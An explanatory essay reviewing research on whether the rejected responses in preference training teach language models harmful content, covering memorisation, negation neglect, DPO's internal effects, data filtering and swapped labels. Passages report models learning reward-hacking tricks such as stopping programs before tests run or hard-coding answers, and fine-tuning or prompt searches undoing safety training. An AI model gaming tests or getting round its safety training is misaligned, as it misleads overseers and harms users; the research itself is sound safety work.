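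The experiment more closely resembles training on rejected responses that contain an actual secret, such as a leaked password, an unpublished software vulnerability or someone's home address. A model can't predict these strings from general knowledge, so it has to store them to learn to avoid them precisely. Roger recommends that AI labs limit the sensitive information in their training data, even when it always comes with the lowest reward, or show that the effect is very unlikely to occur. Limiting this information should have almost no effect on moral training. A developer can replace the address in a stalker's message with a made-up one, and the message will still be just as good an example of stalking.

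### Reciting a text and recognising it

Random passwords are an artificial case. In *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* (2025), Pappu, Porter and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google studied how much text a model memorises in more typical preference training. They had a model write 6,554 short Python programs that used a fictitious cryptography library, so that no other model could have seen the code before. They then used these programs at different stages of training and tested whether the final model could reproduce them.

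An example counted as memorised if a model given its beginning continued with nearly the original text, allowing about one edit for every ten characters, and a control model that had not trained on these programs did not. The control matters because code is repetitive, and a good model will often guess the next line correctly without having seen it.

The programs came in two groups. In the first, the researchers tested for whole lines of code. In the second, they planted file paths containing fictitious people's names to represent private information.

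| How the programs entered training | Model | Code memorised | File paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model in RLHF | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference learning | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Direct preference learning | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The language model learned almost nothing through the reward model, whose scores can convey very little of a program. When Pappu and colleagues loosened the penalty for drifting from the original model, the language model began to answer every prompt with a single "#", the sign that opens a comment in Python. Many of the highly scored lines were comments, and this was apparently all the language model learned from the scores. They also found little memorisation with a larger model, Gemini Pro, including when the reward model's training data came from HH-RLHF.

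There are two reasons not to apply the rows for direct preference learning to rejected responses, although they look bad for DPO. The method was Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever larger one. More importantly, the researchers measured only text with a positive label, including the programs with the planted file paths, so the study has no data on rejected text. Direct preference learning makes positively labelled text more likely, so it unsurprisingly led to about as much memorised code as imitation did, although the models reproduced far fewer of the file paths.

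The reward-model result is also relevant to rejected text, because a recipe in a rejected response could reach the model only through the same scores, and those scores would discourage the model from writing it. It seems reasonable to expect even less leakage than the 0.9 percent for positive examples, although nobody has measured it in this setting.

Text that a model has memorised is harder to remove. In another part of the study, a model memorised 319 programs through imitation and was then trained with reinforcement learning on other data, after which 43 to 47 percent of the programs were still memorised. If a model memorises an evil text through imitation, later preference training may well leave it in place.

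Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) did test rejected responses separately in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*. They asked the weaker question of whether someone who already has a text can tell that the model trained on it. Their test divides the text's probability under the tuned model by its probability under a reference model. An unusually high ratio suggests that the text was a chosen response in training, and an unusually low one suggests a rejected response.

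The table shows how well this worked for Mistral-7B, trained on answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The chosen answer was the one with more votes. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

| Training | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Both answers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| RLHF | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
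| DPO | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

DPO left a clear trace of the rejected answers and RLHF left almost none, which fits how the methods work, since only DPO trains the language model on the rejected text. The score of 0.61 after imitation alone suggests the test could already distinguish some of the rejected answers before DPO began, so DPO may not account for all of the 0.76.

This kind of trace is a privacy problem because it can reveal whose answers a company used. It is a much smaller problem for harmful knowledge, because anyone checking whether a poison recipe was in the training data must already have the recipe.

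Feng and colleagues also trained models on film reviews, where the chosen response was the more positive one. For models with at least two billion parameters, detection of rejected reviews fell to about 0.6. They attribute this to how easy the task was. Mistral-7B could tell chosen from rejected reviews more than 90 percent of the time after a fifth of one pass through the data, so memorising particular reviews would have helped little. Telling a saint's answer from a villain's should also be easy for a modern model, which suggests that it would memorise relatively little of what the villain wrote. The risk of memorisation would be greater for pairs that differ subtly.

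All these figures depend on what counts as memorised. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 13B, an open model with public training data, only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model then wrote questions and answers, many of them close to examples from its fine-tuning data. One arithmetic problem differed from the original mainly in its wrong answer options. The two were 70 percent similar when compared letter by letter, which is below the usual threshold for memorisation, but scored 0.986 out of 1 when compared by meaning. The researchers conservatively estimate that matching letters would miss at least nine tenths of the data that a user can extract in this way.

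A harmful recipe is still the same recipe when its steps are reworded, so the rates that Pappu and colleagues found could be too low. But comparing meanings makes it easier to mistake a lucky guess for memorization, an error that Pappu and colleagues used a control model to guard against. Barbero and colleagues studied the examples that OLMo 2 learned to imitate. They did not search for the rejected responses in the 378,000 DPO examples that were also part of its training.

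### Imitating text that comes with a warning

Developers can also label bad text as bad and train the model to imitate the whole document, including the label. The evidence suggests that this works much worse, although it seems like a gentler way to teach the same thing.

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that presented an invented claim and warned that it was false. They then measured how often the models answered questions about the claim as if it were true. This belief rate rose from 2.5 percent before the training to 88.6 percent after it. When the documents had no warnings, it rose to 92.4 percent. The warnings therefore prevented only about 4 percent of the increase.

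The position of the negation made a large difference. Suppose the invented claim is that a mayor swam the English Channel. A document that tells the story and adds that it is untrue will tend to teach the model that the mayor swam the Channel. If the negation is inside the sentence, as in "the mayor did not swim the Channel," the model mostly learns correctly that the mayor didn't.

The same failure can affect behaviour. Mayne and colleagues also trained models on chat transcripts flagged as malicious, and the models could pick up the conduct despite the flag. This result is the closest to moral training. A developer who collects examples of an assistant deceiving its users, marks them as unacceptable and trains a model to imitate them may end up with a more deceptive assistant.

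A small follow-up project applied the idea to reward hacking, where a model scores well on a task without doing it. The documents described tricks for passing programming tests, such as making the program stop before the tests run. One set presented the tricks plainly, and the other added warnings at the beginning and end. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, learned about the tricks from both sets. When asked about reward hacking in general, it mentioned them much more often than a copy that had not been trained on the documents.

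The effect on the model's behavior was less clear. In later reinforcement learning on flawed programming problems, models trained on either set of documents cheated more than the copy that hadn't trained on them. But they mostly cheated by writing the expected answers directly into their programs, which they didn't need the documents to discover. Each condition had only two runs, and the results varied widely between them. The project supports the finding that warnings don't stop a model from learning the content, but provides little evidence about how the model then behaves.

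### Why the label fails where DPO does not

Imitating labelled text and lowering its probability are opposite operations, even if a person would describe both as showing the model what not to do. Write $c$ for a warning and $y$ for the bad text that follows it. A model that imitates the whole document minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(c, y) = -\log \pi_\theta(c) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid c)$$

The second term trains the model to imitate the bad text $y$ in the ordinary way. Every training step makes $y$ more likely after the warning, and nothing in the formula makes it less likely elsewhere. The developer relies on the model to associate the bad text with the warning and leave it out otherwise. But the model uses the same weights in every context, so part of the increase carries over to prompts without the warning.

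DPO makes the rejected text less likely after the prompt, and if that change carries over to other contexts, the text becomes less likely there too. A model that ignores the context of a rejected response therefore becomes more cautious than it needs to be, whereas one that ignores the context of a warning it was trained to imitate becomes more inclined to write the bad text. Roger's model used its rejected passwords only after an elaborate third phase of training, and even then the effect was tiny.

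The exception for negation inside the sentence also makes sense on this account. When the model imitates "the mayor did not swim the Channel", the words it learns to write are true, and it doesn't have to associate them with a separate warning.

It follows that a developer should ask which tokens the model learns to produce. Whether the bad text carries a label matters less. Among common training methods:

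- DPO on safety pairs such as PKU-SafeRLHF lowers the probability of the rejected text. Negation Neglect is not evidence about this case.
- RLHF keeps the dataset's rejected text in the reward model, and the language model receives only scores.
- Some methods do imitate bad text under a label. Roger gives the example of decision transformers, which learn to continue sequences that begin with a low or a high desired reward, and notes that researchers have used similar training to give language models human preferences in pretraining. The developer later asks only for high-reward text. Information could easily leak from the low-reward examples, because the model has practised writing them.
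- Fine-tuning a model to criticise bad answers can belong to either group. If the bad answer is part of the prompt, developers usually leave it out of the loss, and the model learns to write only the criticism. If the model has to write out the bad answer before criticising it, it practises the bad answer.

Developers often train a model to imitate the chosen responses before starting DPO. This is harmless if the labels are right, but Duan and colleagues found toxic chosen responses in common safety datasets. Mislabelled chosen responses may well put more harmful text into a model than correctly labelled rejected ones do.

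### What DPO changes inside the model

Experiments on memorisation test what a model writes, while another group of researchers has looked inside models to find out what DPO does to toxic language (insults, slurs and obscenity). The models had already learned this language in pretraining, so the results are only weak evidence about whether DPO teaches models anything new, but they show how much toxic language DPO removes.

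Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019 with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. A neuron has a key, the pattern that switches it on, and a value, the vector it then adds to the model's internal state. The value makes some words more likely and others less likely. To find the toxic neurons, the researchers first trained a simple classifier that recognised toxic comments from the model's internal state with 94 percent accuracy. They then picked the 128 neurons whose values were closest to the direction the classifier had learned for toxicity. Many of these neurons made swear words or insults more likely.

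Next they applied DPO with 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote both continuations in each pair, one normally and the other while the classifier steered it towards toxic language. The average toxicity of the model's answers to provocative prompts, as rated by an automatic scorer, fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

DPO left the toxic neurons almost unchanged. It altered every weight in the model slightly, and together these changes shifted the model's internal state so that it matched the toxic neurons' keys less closely. The neurons therefore switched on less. Lee and colleagues call this a bypass. They confirmed it by multiplying the keys of just seven toxic neurons by ten to make them respond more strongly. Toxicity returned to 0.458, as high as before DPO, and the model's text was just as fluent.

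This account was right about the main point, but its explanation of the mechanism was incomplete. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). In each original model, they set chosen groups of neurons to their activity levels after DPO and left everything else alone. If DPO worked by quieting toxic neurons, adjusting those neurons should have reproduced most of its effect.

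| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons adjusted | Four larger groups adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The most toxic neurons accounted for 2.5 to 24 percent of the reduction. The rest came from small shifts spread over the whole network. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from the toxic direction and the others moved towards it, and the reduction was the difference between the two. The four groups in the last column contain all the neurons that moved away. Some promote toxic words and became less active, while others suppress them and became more active. Adjusting only these neurons sometimes reduced toxicity more than DPO did, probably because DPO also moved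 the other neurons in the wrong direction.

Yang and colleagues could also imitate DPO without any training. They made tiny adjustments to about half of the neurons, depending on whether each pointed towards or away from toxicity. In one version, they worked out the toxic direction from only ten words, five obscene and five friendly ones such as "hello" and "thanks". The results were broadly comparable to those of DPO with more than 24,000 pairs, though the quality of the text fell somewhat. So these models already had an internal representation of toxicity, and DPO could work by using it, without storing the particular insults in the rejected responses.

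This doesn't rule out that DPO stored some of them. Very small changes to the weights can carry information, and all of Roger's 2,560 forbidden passwords would fit in about 24 kilobytes. The interpretability work measured an overall direction for toxicity and could not detect whether a model had memorised a particular sentence.

In practice, someone can undo a bypass. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, reduced toxicity with DPO and then fine-tuned the models on only ten toxic examples. In GPT-2 Medium, DPO had lowered toxicity from 0.513 to 0.224, and the ten examples raised it to 0.357, reversing nearly half of the reduction. In Gemma-2B, toxicity had fallen from 0.486 to 0.244 and rose to 0.304. An automated search for prompts that restore the old behaviour raised toxicity in GPT-2 Medium to 0.660,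 higher than before DPO, but had very little effect on Gemma-2B.

Other ways of lowering a text's probability have the same weakness. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested methods meant to make a model forget facts from pretraining. One method, gradient ascent, lowers the probability of the unwanted text much as DPO does with a rejected response, but with no chosen response to balance it. For every method that left the model's other abilities intact, the researchers could recover at least 88 percent of the model's original accuracy on those facts.

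REPO, a method proposed by Sepahvand and colleagues, uses the rejected half of each pair differently. It attaches a small classifier to the model's last layer to predict from the internal state whether a token belongs to the toxic or the harmless continuation. The language model is trained at the same time to make the classifier fail, while a second loss term keeps the model's behaviour on the harmless text close to the original. If the method succeeds, the model's internal state during a toxic continuation looks like its state during a harmless one, so the next layer receives nothing specific to toxic text.

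REPO lowered the toxicity of GPT-2 Medium to 0.206, slightly below the DPO result, and the ten toxic examples raised it to only 0.294, compared with 0.357 for DPO. Gemma-2B's toxicity was 0.215 after REPO and 0.257 after the ten examples. The prompt search that had overcome DPO's training on GPT-2 Medium had almost no effect on REPO's. These are small models, and toxic language is easier to locate than a dangerous procedure, so the method may not work as well on harmful knowledge. REPO needs the same evil text as DPO but uses it more thoroughly.

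## How much the evil examples add to what the model already knew

The best reply to the worry that evil examples teach harmful content is that they seem to add very little to what a model learned in pretraining, since the pretraining text already covers lying, cruelty and crime at length. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) examined the text used to train language models of the time and found a good deal of toxic and abusive language. Further training could make a model less likely to write such language unprompted, but the right prompt would still draw it out.

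### Three million tokens against 15 trillion

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 preference pairs whose rejected responses are 300 tokens long, a few short paragraphs each. That makes 3 million tokens of evil text. Large models now pretrain on something like 15 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used 15.5 trillion for the model it describes in *Kimi K2* (2025). The share is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 300}{15{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.0000002 = 0.00002\%$$

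The rejected responses are one five-millionth the size of the pretraining data, which also includes passages about wrongdoing. If only one pretraining token in 100,000 came from such a passage, the model would have been trained on 150 million of those tokens, fifty times as many as the rejected responses contain.

This is a good argument that the pairs can't add much to a model's general knowledge of how people behave badly. The argument is weaker for any particular text, because the texts a model is trained on don't all influence it equally.

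The evil text may add more than its share of total training suggests, partly because it is concentrated at the end of training, where it makes up about half of the response text. In Sepahvand and colleagues' experiment, ten toxic examples undid nearly half of DPO's effect, though their share of GPT-2's total training would have made them seem negligible. However, the model was trained to imitate those examples, and the result concerns its disposition, not its knowledge.

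The sum also leaves out repetition. Training on the file three times would raise the total to 9 million tokens, which is still trivial. Repetition within the file could matter more. A model that writes 10,000 villainous answers may well reuse the same few schemes, so that one trick appears in hundreds of them. The model did memorise Roger's forbidden passwords, which appeared 60 times each.

Most importantly, how much an example adds to the model's knowledge of a given fact depends on how much pretraining text dealt with that fact, so 15 trillion is often the wrong number to divide by. Novels and advice columns are full of people ignoring their parents, so Todd's evening adds nothing measurable. But an unpublished software vulnerability appears in no pretraining text, so a single rejected response that describes it would be the model's only training data on it.

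### Knowing, recognising and doing

In the grandparent scam, a caller pretends to be a grandchild who urgently needs bail money. Any pretrained model could say in one sentence that this is wrong. Recognising the scam is harder, because the model has to infer it from the caller's hurry, plea for secrecy and request for cash. Carrying it out requires a phone number, the family's names, a story that stays believable after a few questions and someone to collect the money.

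A model probably doesn't learn that cruelty is wrong from moral pairs, since base models already separate the main moral categories. The pairs are better suited to teaching a model to recognize wrong acts, because they set a wrong act beside a right one in the same situation.

Whether the evil examples also teach a model how to carry out a harmful act depends on the act. An insult consists of words, so a model that has learned to recognise insults can probably write them. Making a virus more infectious requires exact laboratory facts, but a model needs almost none of those facts to recognise that someone is asking for help with it.

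Models that are better at identifying toxic language also tend to write more of it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic text from the Pile, a large public collection of training text, before pretraining made a model worse at identifying toxicity and less likely to write it. The same happened with C4, another collection. Removing low-quality text instead also made the model worse at identifying toxicity, but the model wrote more of it.

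### When exposure to bad text helps

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) provides the older evidence that a model can benefit from bad text. The researchers trained small models, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. For the test on toxic language, a classifier scored every sentence in 1.95 million documents from the Pile. The method that worked best overall, conditional training, put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence and trained the model to imitate all of the text, including the markers. To generate text, the researchers prompted the model with the "good" marker.

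Each model then wrote 4,096 samples, which the classifier scored for toxicity from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training, about a thirteenth as much. Removing the worst documents also worked well, but in two of the three tasks (avoiding personal information and following a style guide for Python code) it reduced general ability more than any other method.

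The markers also worked better when models had them from the start of training. Models that had them only for the second half of their training text leaked 0.0018 items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0013 for models that had them throughout. An automated attacker using hostile prompts needed ten rounds to make the model that had markers throughout leak as much as the model that got them late leaked after one round.

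These results can be reconciled with those of Mayne and colleagues, whose models came to believe false claims despite the warnings around them. Korbak and colleagues measured what a model writes after the "good" marker, and a model can retain every "bad" sentence and still score well on that test. Their markers also contrasted good and bad text across millions of sentences, which gave the model far more practice in distinguishing the two than a warning on a document about one invented claim would.

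Korbak and colleagues also tried a method that is closer to DPO's treatment of rejected responses. Unlikelihood training imitates the good sentences as usual, but for each token of a bad sentence it maximises

$$\log\left(1 - \pi_\theta(\text{token} \mid \text{preceding text})\right)$$

which makes that token less likely. The results varied a lot by task. The method produced the model most resistant to hostile prompts on toxicity, by a wide margin, and the least resistant one on personal information. The model that trained against toxicity also did very badly on a test of reading comprehension. One possible reason for the contrast is that a phone number, like one of Roger's passwords, looks much like any other.

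In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of C4, which is fairly clean web text, and deliberately added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abusive language. Across these versions, the share of 4chan ranged from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5, for a total of 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture.

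The reasoning behind this has to do with how a network stores concepts. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions to keep them in, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept,

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is the direction that represents the concept, scaled to length 1. In a toy network with 12 patterns and only four dimensions, the patterns that were rare in the training data were the most entangled, and they became less so as the researchers added examples. If toxicity is rare in the training text, then, its direction may run close to those of harmless concepts, and suppressing it will damage them as well.

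The full-sized experiment compared several ways of making the finished models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts the model's internal state away from the toxic direction while it writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on Toxigen, a set of prompts about minority groups, for models trained on data with no 4chan text and on data with 10 percent 4chan text.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
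|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, but every treatment left it less toxic than its clean counterpart. Its lowest toxicity score came from strong steering, which also made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering is a better comparison because it brought the 4chan model's toxicity below the clean model's best score while harming its general ability much less.

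Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states also separated toxic from harmless text more accurately in the model with the most 4chan text than in the clean one, although the average difference was only about one percentage point. Under an automated jailbreak, strong steering cut the attack's success rate from 80 to 46 percent for the clean model and from 82 to 38.5 percent for the model with 10 percent 4chan text. Above 10 percent, however, toxicity under steering began to rise again.

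The benefit for DPO is the most relevant here, and Li and colleagues obtained it with the general pairs in UltraFeedback, not with pairs about toxicity. But the rejected half of a moral dataset shouldn't be credited with the same effect. At 10 percent, the model was trained to imitate roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan, several hundred times as many as the 10,000 rejected responses contain. If the pairs are too small an addition to corrupt the model, they are also too small to teach it what the 4chan text did. Any help they give the model in recognizing harmful content must come from the contrast between the two responses.

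An attacker who can switch off the steering gets a model that is more toxic than it would have been if its developers had left 4chan out of the training data.

### When leaving text out helps

The results for dangerous science are quite different from those for toxic language. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the largest open experiment of this kind, compared 6.9-billion-parameter models pretrained on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats.

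The filter used key terms that another model had listed from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. It flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. The strict version removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42 percent of the pretraining set. A milder version sent the flagged documents from the last stage of pretraining to a small classifier, which kept nearly half of them in the training data.

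O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about virology and related fields. The questions are harmless in themselves but serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Many are easy to guess. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. They found no loss in abilities unrelated to biology.

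More surprisingly, the filtered models substantially resisted relearning the knowledge, even when the researchers fine-tuned them on the documents the filter had removed, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of the strongest, which scrambles the model's internal state when it processes harmful text, quickly wore off even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same articles did not restore the missing knowledge.

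The attack used about a hundred times as many tokens as the rejected responses in the calculation, and it trained the model to write those tokens. So 10,000 moral pairs seem very unlikely to teach a model a dangerous field of science from scratch. This does not rule out the model learning a single procedure. For that, a rejected response would need to contain only one page of a laboratory manual, and a set of exam questions across all of virology would not reveal whether the model had memorised that page.

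False instructions may not be harmless either. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the dangerous documents so that the biology was wrong, expecting that training on them would reduce the models' knowledge further. Instead, it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on the tests, which would be a much smaller problem than real knowledge. Still, a developer probably shouldn't assume that a villain's recipe is safe to include just because it wouldn't work.

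Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When the researchers put the relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well, even though they lacked those facts without it.

O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why removing bad text can help with biology and hurt with toxicity. They suggest that exact scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so if a developer removes them, the model has no other way to work out the facts. Under this hypothesis, rudeness and willingness to go along with harmful requests require no exact knowledge, and a model can pick them up from almost anything people write. They also tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and generally harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models.

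Hacking falls somewhere in between. In October 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify), after removing cyberattack material from its training. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company did not want to release open weights that would extend what AI can do in cyberattacks.

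Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as its predecessor, Kimi K3, with a great deal of further training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company removed the security material from two later stages, mid-training (between pretraining and fine-tuning) and reinforcement learning. The model presumably kept whatever it had learned about hacking from its original pretraining. Nobody had set out to teach it to hack, but it had steadily become better at hacking as Moonshot scaled up the later training.

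The company's test asks the model to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version that had trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81 percent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the score of the older Kimi K3 as 33.3 percent. So the removal took back about a sixth of the improvement. (It also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, which sounds a good deal more impressive and describes the same result.)

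Most of the gain evidently came from training that wasn't specifically about attacks. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and Moonshot kept the general coding tasks. In tests on three simulated networks, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the released model was still about as capable as a leading closed model from June of that year.

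A rejected response containing some attack code adds little for a model like this, because the model could have worked out most of the code itself. The exception is again an unpublished fact, which the model couldn't work out through skill alone.

### A filtered model with an unfiltered villain

The argument that the model has already read the harmful content fails when a developer has filtered that content out of the pretraining data. Suppose a pretraining set contains 3 million tokens about some dangerous procedure, and a filter removes 99 percent of them. If the developer then trains the model on 10,000 moral pairs, and 1,000 of the rejected responses describe the procedure, the training reintroduces the kind of content the filter removed.

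| | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens about the procedure in pretraining | 3,000,000 | 30,000 |
| Tokens about it in rejected responses | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Rejected responses compared with pretraining | One tenth as much | Ten times as much |

The figures are invented, but the effect does not depend on them. The same file adds a tenth to the unfiltered model's training text on the subject but makes up most of the filtered model's. It is a negligible share of all the training text in both cases, so the figure of 0.00002 percent is poor reassurance about a filtered model.

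The filtered model might learn little more from those responses than a general aversion to the subject, or it might retain some of the procedure as negative knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had difficulty restoring a filtered model's knowledge even with a thousand times as much text, but they were trying to restore a whole field, and their text did not repeat a single procedure over and over.

The danger would be greatest with an open-weight model and a private set of training pairs, since anyone who has the pairs can read the harmful content without using the model. Someone who has only the weights would need to extract the procedure from them, but the developer may have already done the hard part by producing the training data. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the main obstacle for anyone trying to undo a filter, given that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than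 $200,000 to make. A developer who hires experts to write realistic evil answers has spent a similar amount on data an attacker would need, and may give away some trace of that data with the weights.

Evil examples can teach a model harmful content only if they contain something it doesn't already know. A model that writes its own rejected responses can't include dangerous virology it never learned. If the developer filtered that detail out of the pretraining data, taking evil answers from an unfiltered model or a public safety dataset brings it back. This mistake is easy to make because different teams often handle pretraining and preference training, and filtering the pretraining data doesn't filter the preference data. Removing harmful detail from the preference pairs matters most for models with filtered pretraining data.

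If the filter instead removed ordinary wickedness, the evil examples may help the model by adding some back. A model trained on no text about con artists would get most of its first examples of them from the rejected responses, and the results of Li and colleagues suggest that it would be better off for having them. The examples need to show what a con looks like, but they can leave out specifics such as bank details.

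No one seems to have tested this directly with dangerous knowledge, although O'Brien and colleagues have published the models that would make such a test possible. A researcher could train one of these filtered models with DPO on pairs whose rejected responses contain the missing biology, then fine-tune both that model and an untouched copy on the documents the filter had removed. If the DPO-trained model relearned the subject faster, it must have retained something useful from the rejected responses. Repeating the experiment with equally long rejected responses about harmless biology would show whether the dangerous detail or just the extra practice with biology made the difference.

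## What happens when the evil examples are imitated

DPO lowers the probability of an evil response only if the pair marks that response as rejected. If the label is wrong, a hostile developer swaps the labels on purpose, or someone puts the evil responses into an SFT dataset, training teaches the model to write the evil text. The effects can be much worse than any that researchers have traced to correctly labelled rejected responses.

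### Wrong labels

DPO gives a pair with swapped labels extra influence, because the weight $\sigma(-m)$ is largest when the model's ranking is the opposite of the label. Todd's pair ended with a margin of 3.8 and a weight of 0.022. Suppose the dataset also contains a similar story whose annotator preferred the ignored call. If the model scores the two stories alike, the swapped pair has a margin of −3.8 and a weight of 0.978, about 45 times the weight of Todd's pair.

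If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of otherwise similar pairs have swapped labels, the correct and swapped pairs cancel out when

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) = \varepsilon\,\sigma(m), \quad \text{so} \quad m = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The margin stops growing at 4.6 when 1 percent of the labels are wrong, and at 2.2 when 10 percent are wrong. Random mistakes therefore mostly weaken the preference for virtue, at least until the model starts memorising individual pairs. Systematic mistakes can do more damage because the model can learn the pattern behind them. If annotators prefer the cruel response whenever it is funny, the model may learn to be cruel only when it jokes.

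*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, found a similar effect in OLMo 2 7B by comparing the model just before and just after DPO. Both versions refused a plain request for a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the user added a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit, the earlier version still refused, but the later one often complied. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model of the same family.

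To find the pairs responsible, the researchers averaged the model's internal state over each response and subtracted the rejected response's average from the chosen one's. They then looked for pairs where this difference pointed the same way as the change in the model's own answers. In one of the highest-ranked pairs, the prompt was a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, the chosen response was the poem, and the rejected response was a refusal. The researchers then edited the dataset of 378,000 pairs and repeated the DPO training.

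| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Leave out the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not make the model worse at mathematics or at following instructions, or less willing to answer harmless questions. Swapping the labels made it slightly worse at mathematics.

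Some of these labels are matters of opinion, since many people would prefer a mocking poem to a lecture about mockery. The dataset also contained pairs that favoured refusal, including one where the chosen response was a refusal to write a sarcastic review of a children's television show. The model apparently learned a pattern from the labels even though they followed no consistent moral rule.

Chosen responses deserve the most careful checking. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), which combines theory with experiments on several tasks, concludes that the quality of chosen responses largely determines how well DPO works, while the quality of rejected responses matters less.

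### Swapped labels

Leteno and colleagues swapped the labels deliberately to find out how firmly a model holds its moral preferences. They trained the base version of Mistral-7B with DPO on Moral Stories and on their French translation, favouring the moral action in some runs and the immoral one in others. The training sets had 8, 84, 840 or 8,400 pairs. They then compared the two versions of 3,500 unseen stories by perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text of $n$ tokens:

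$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

Lower perplexity means that the model assigns the text a higher probability. Before DPO, neither moral nor immoral actions had clearly lower perplexity. Training had a visible effect with 84 pairs, and with 840 the model favoured the kind of action it was trained to prefer almost every time, whether moral or immoral. Its preference shifted slightly more easily in English than in French.

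These results measure the probability that models assign to sentences, which can differ greatly from how the models behave. Measured by perplexity, the chat version of Mistral-7B favoured the moral action in only 46 percent of the English stories. But when Leteno and colleagues gave it the norm and the situation and asked it to choose between the two actions, it chose the moral one 94 percent of the time. They measured the moral leanings of the DPO-trained models only by perplexity, so nobody knows how often those models would have chosen to ignore Todd's parents.

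Evidence from models' behavior suggests that the two directions are less symmetrical. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in safety training pairs, then judged models by their answers to unsafe questions. They found DPO less effective at making models unsafe than a method that also trains them to imitate the unsafe text.

The symmetry in likelihood still matters for anyone publishing such a dataset, because the same file can be used to train a model toward virtue or evil. Withholding most of the file would give little protection, since 840 pairs are only 7 percent of Moral Stories. Removing the labels wouldn't help, because anyone can see which of Todd's actions is the immoral one. But a hostile developer could have a language model write 840 snubs and broken promises in an afternoon, so publishing Moral Stories probably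 adds little to the danger. The case against publication is much stronger for pairs whose evil answers contain expert detail that would be hard to replace.

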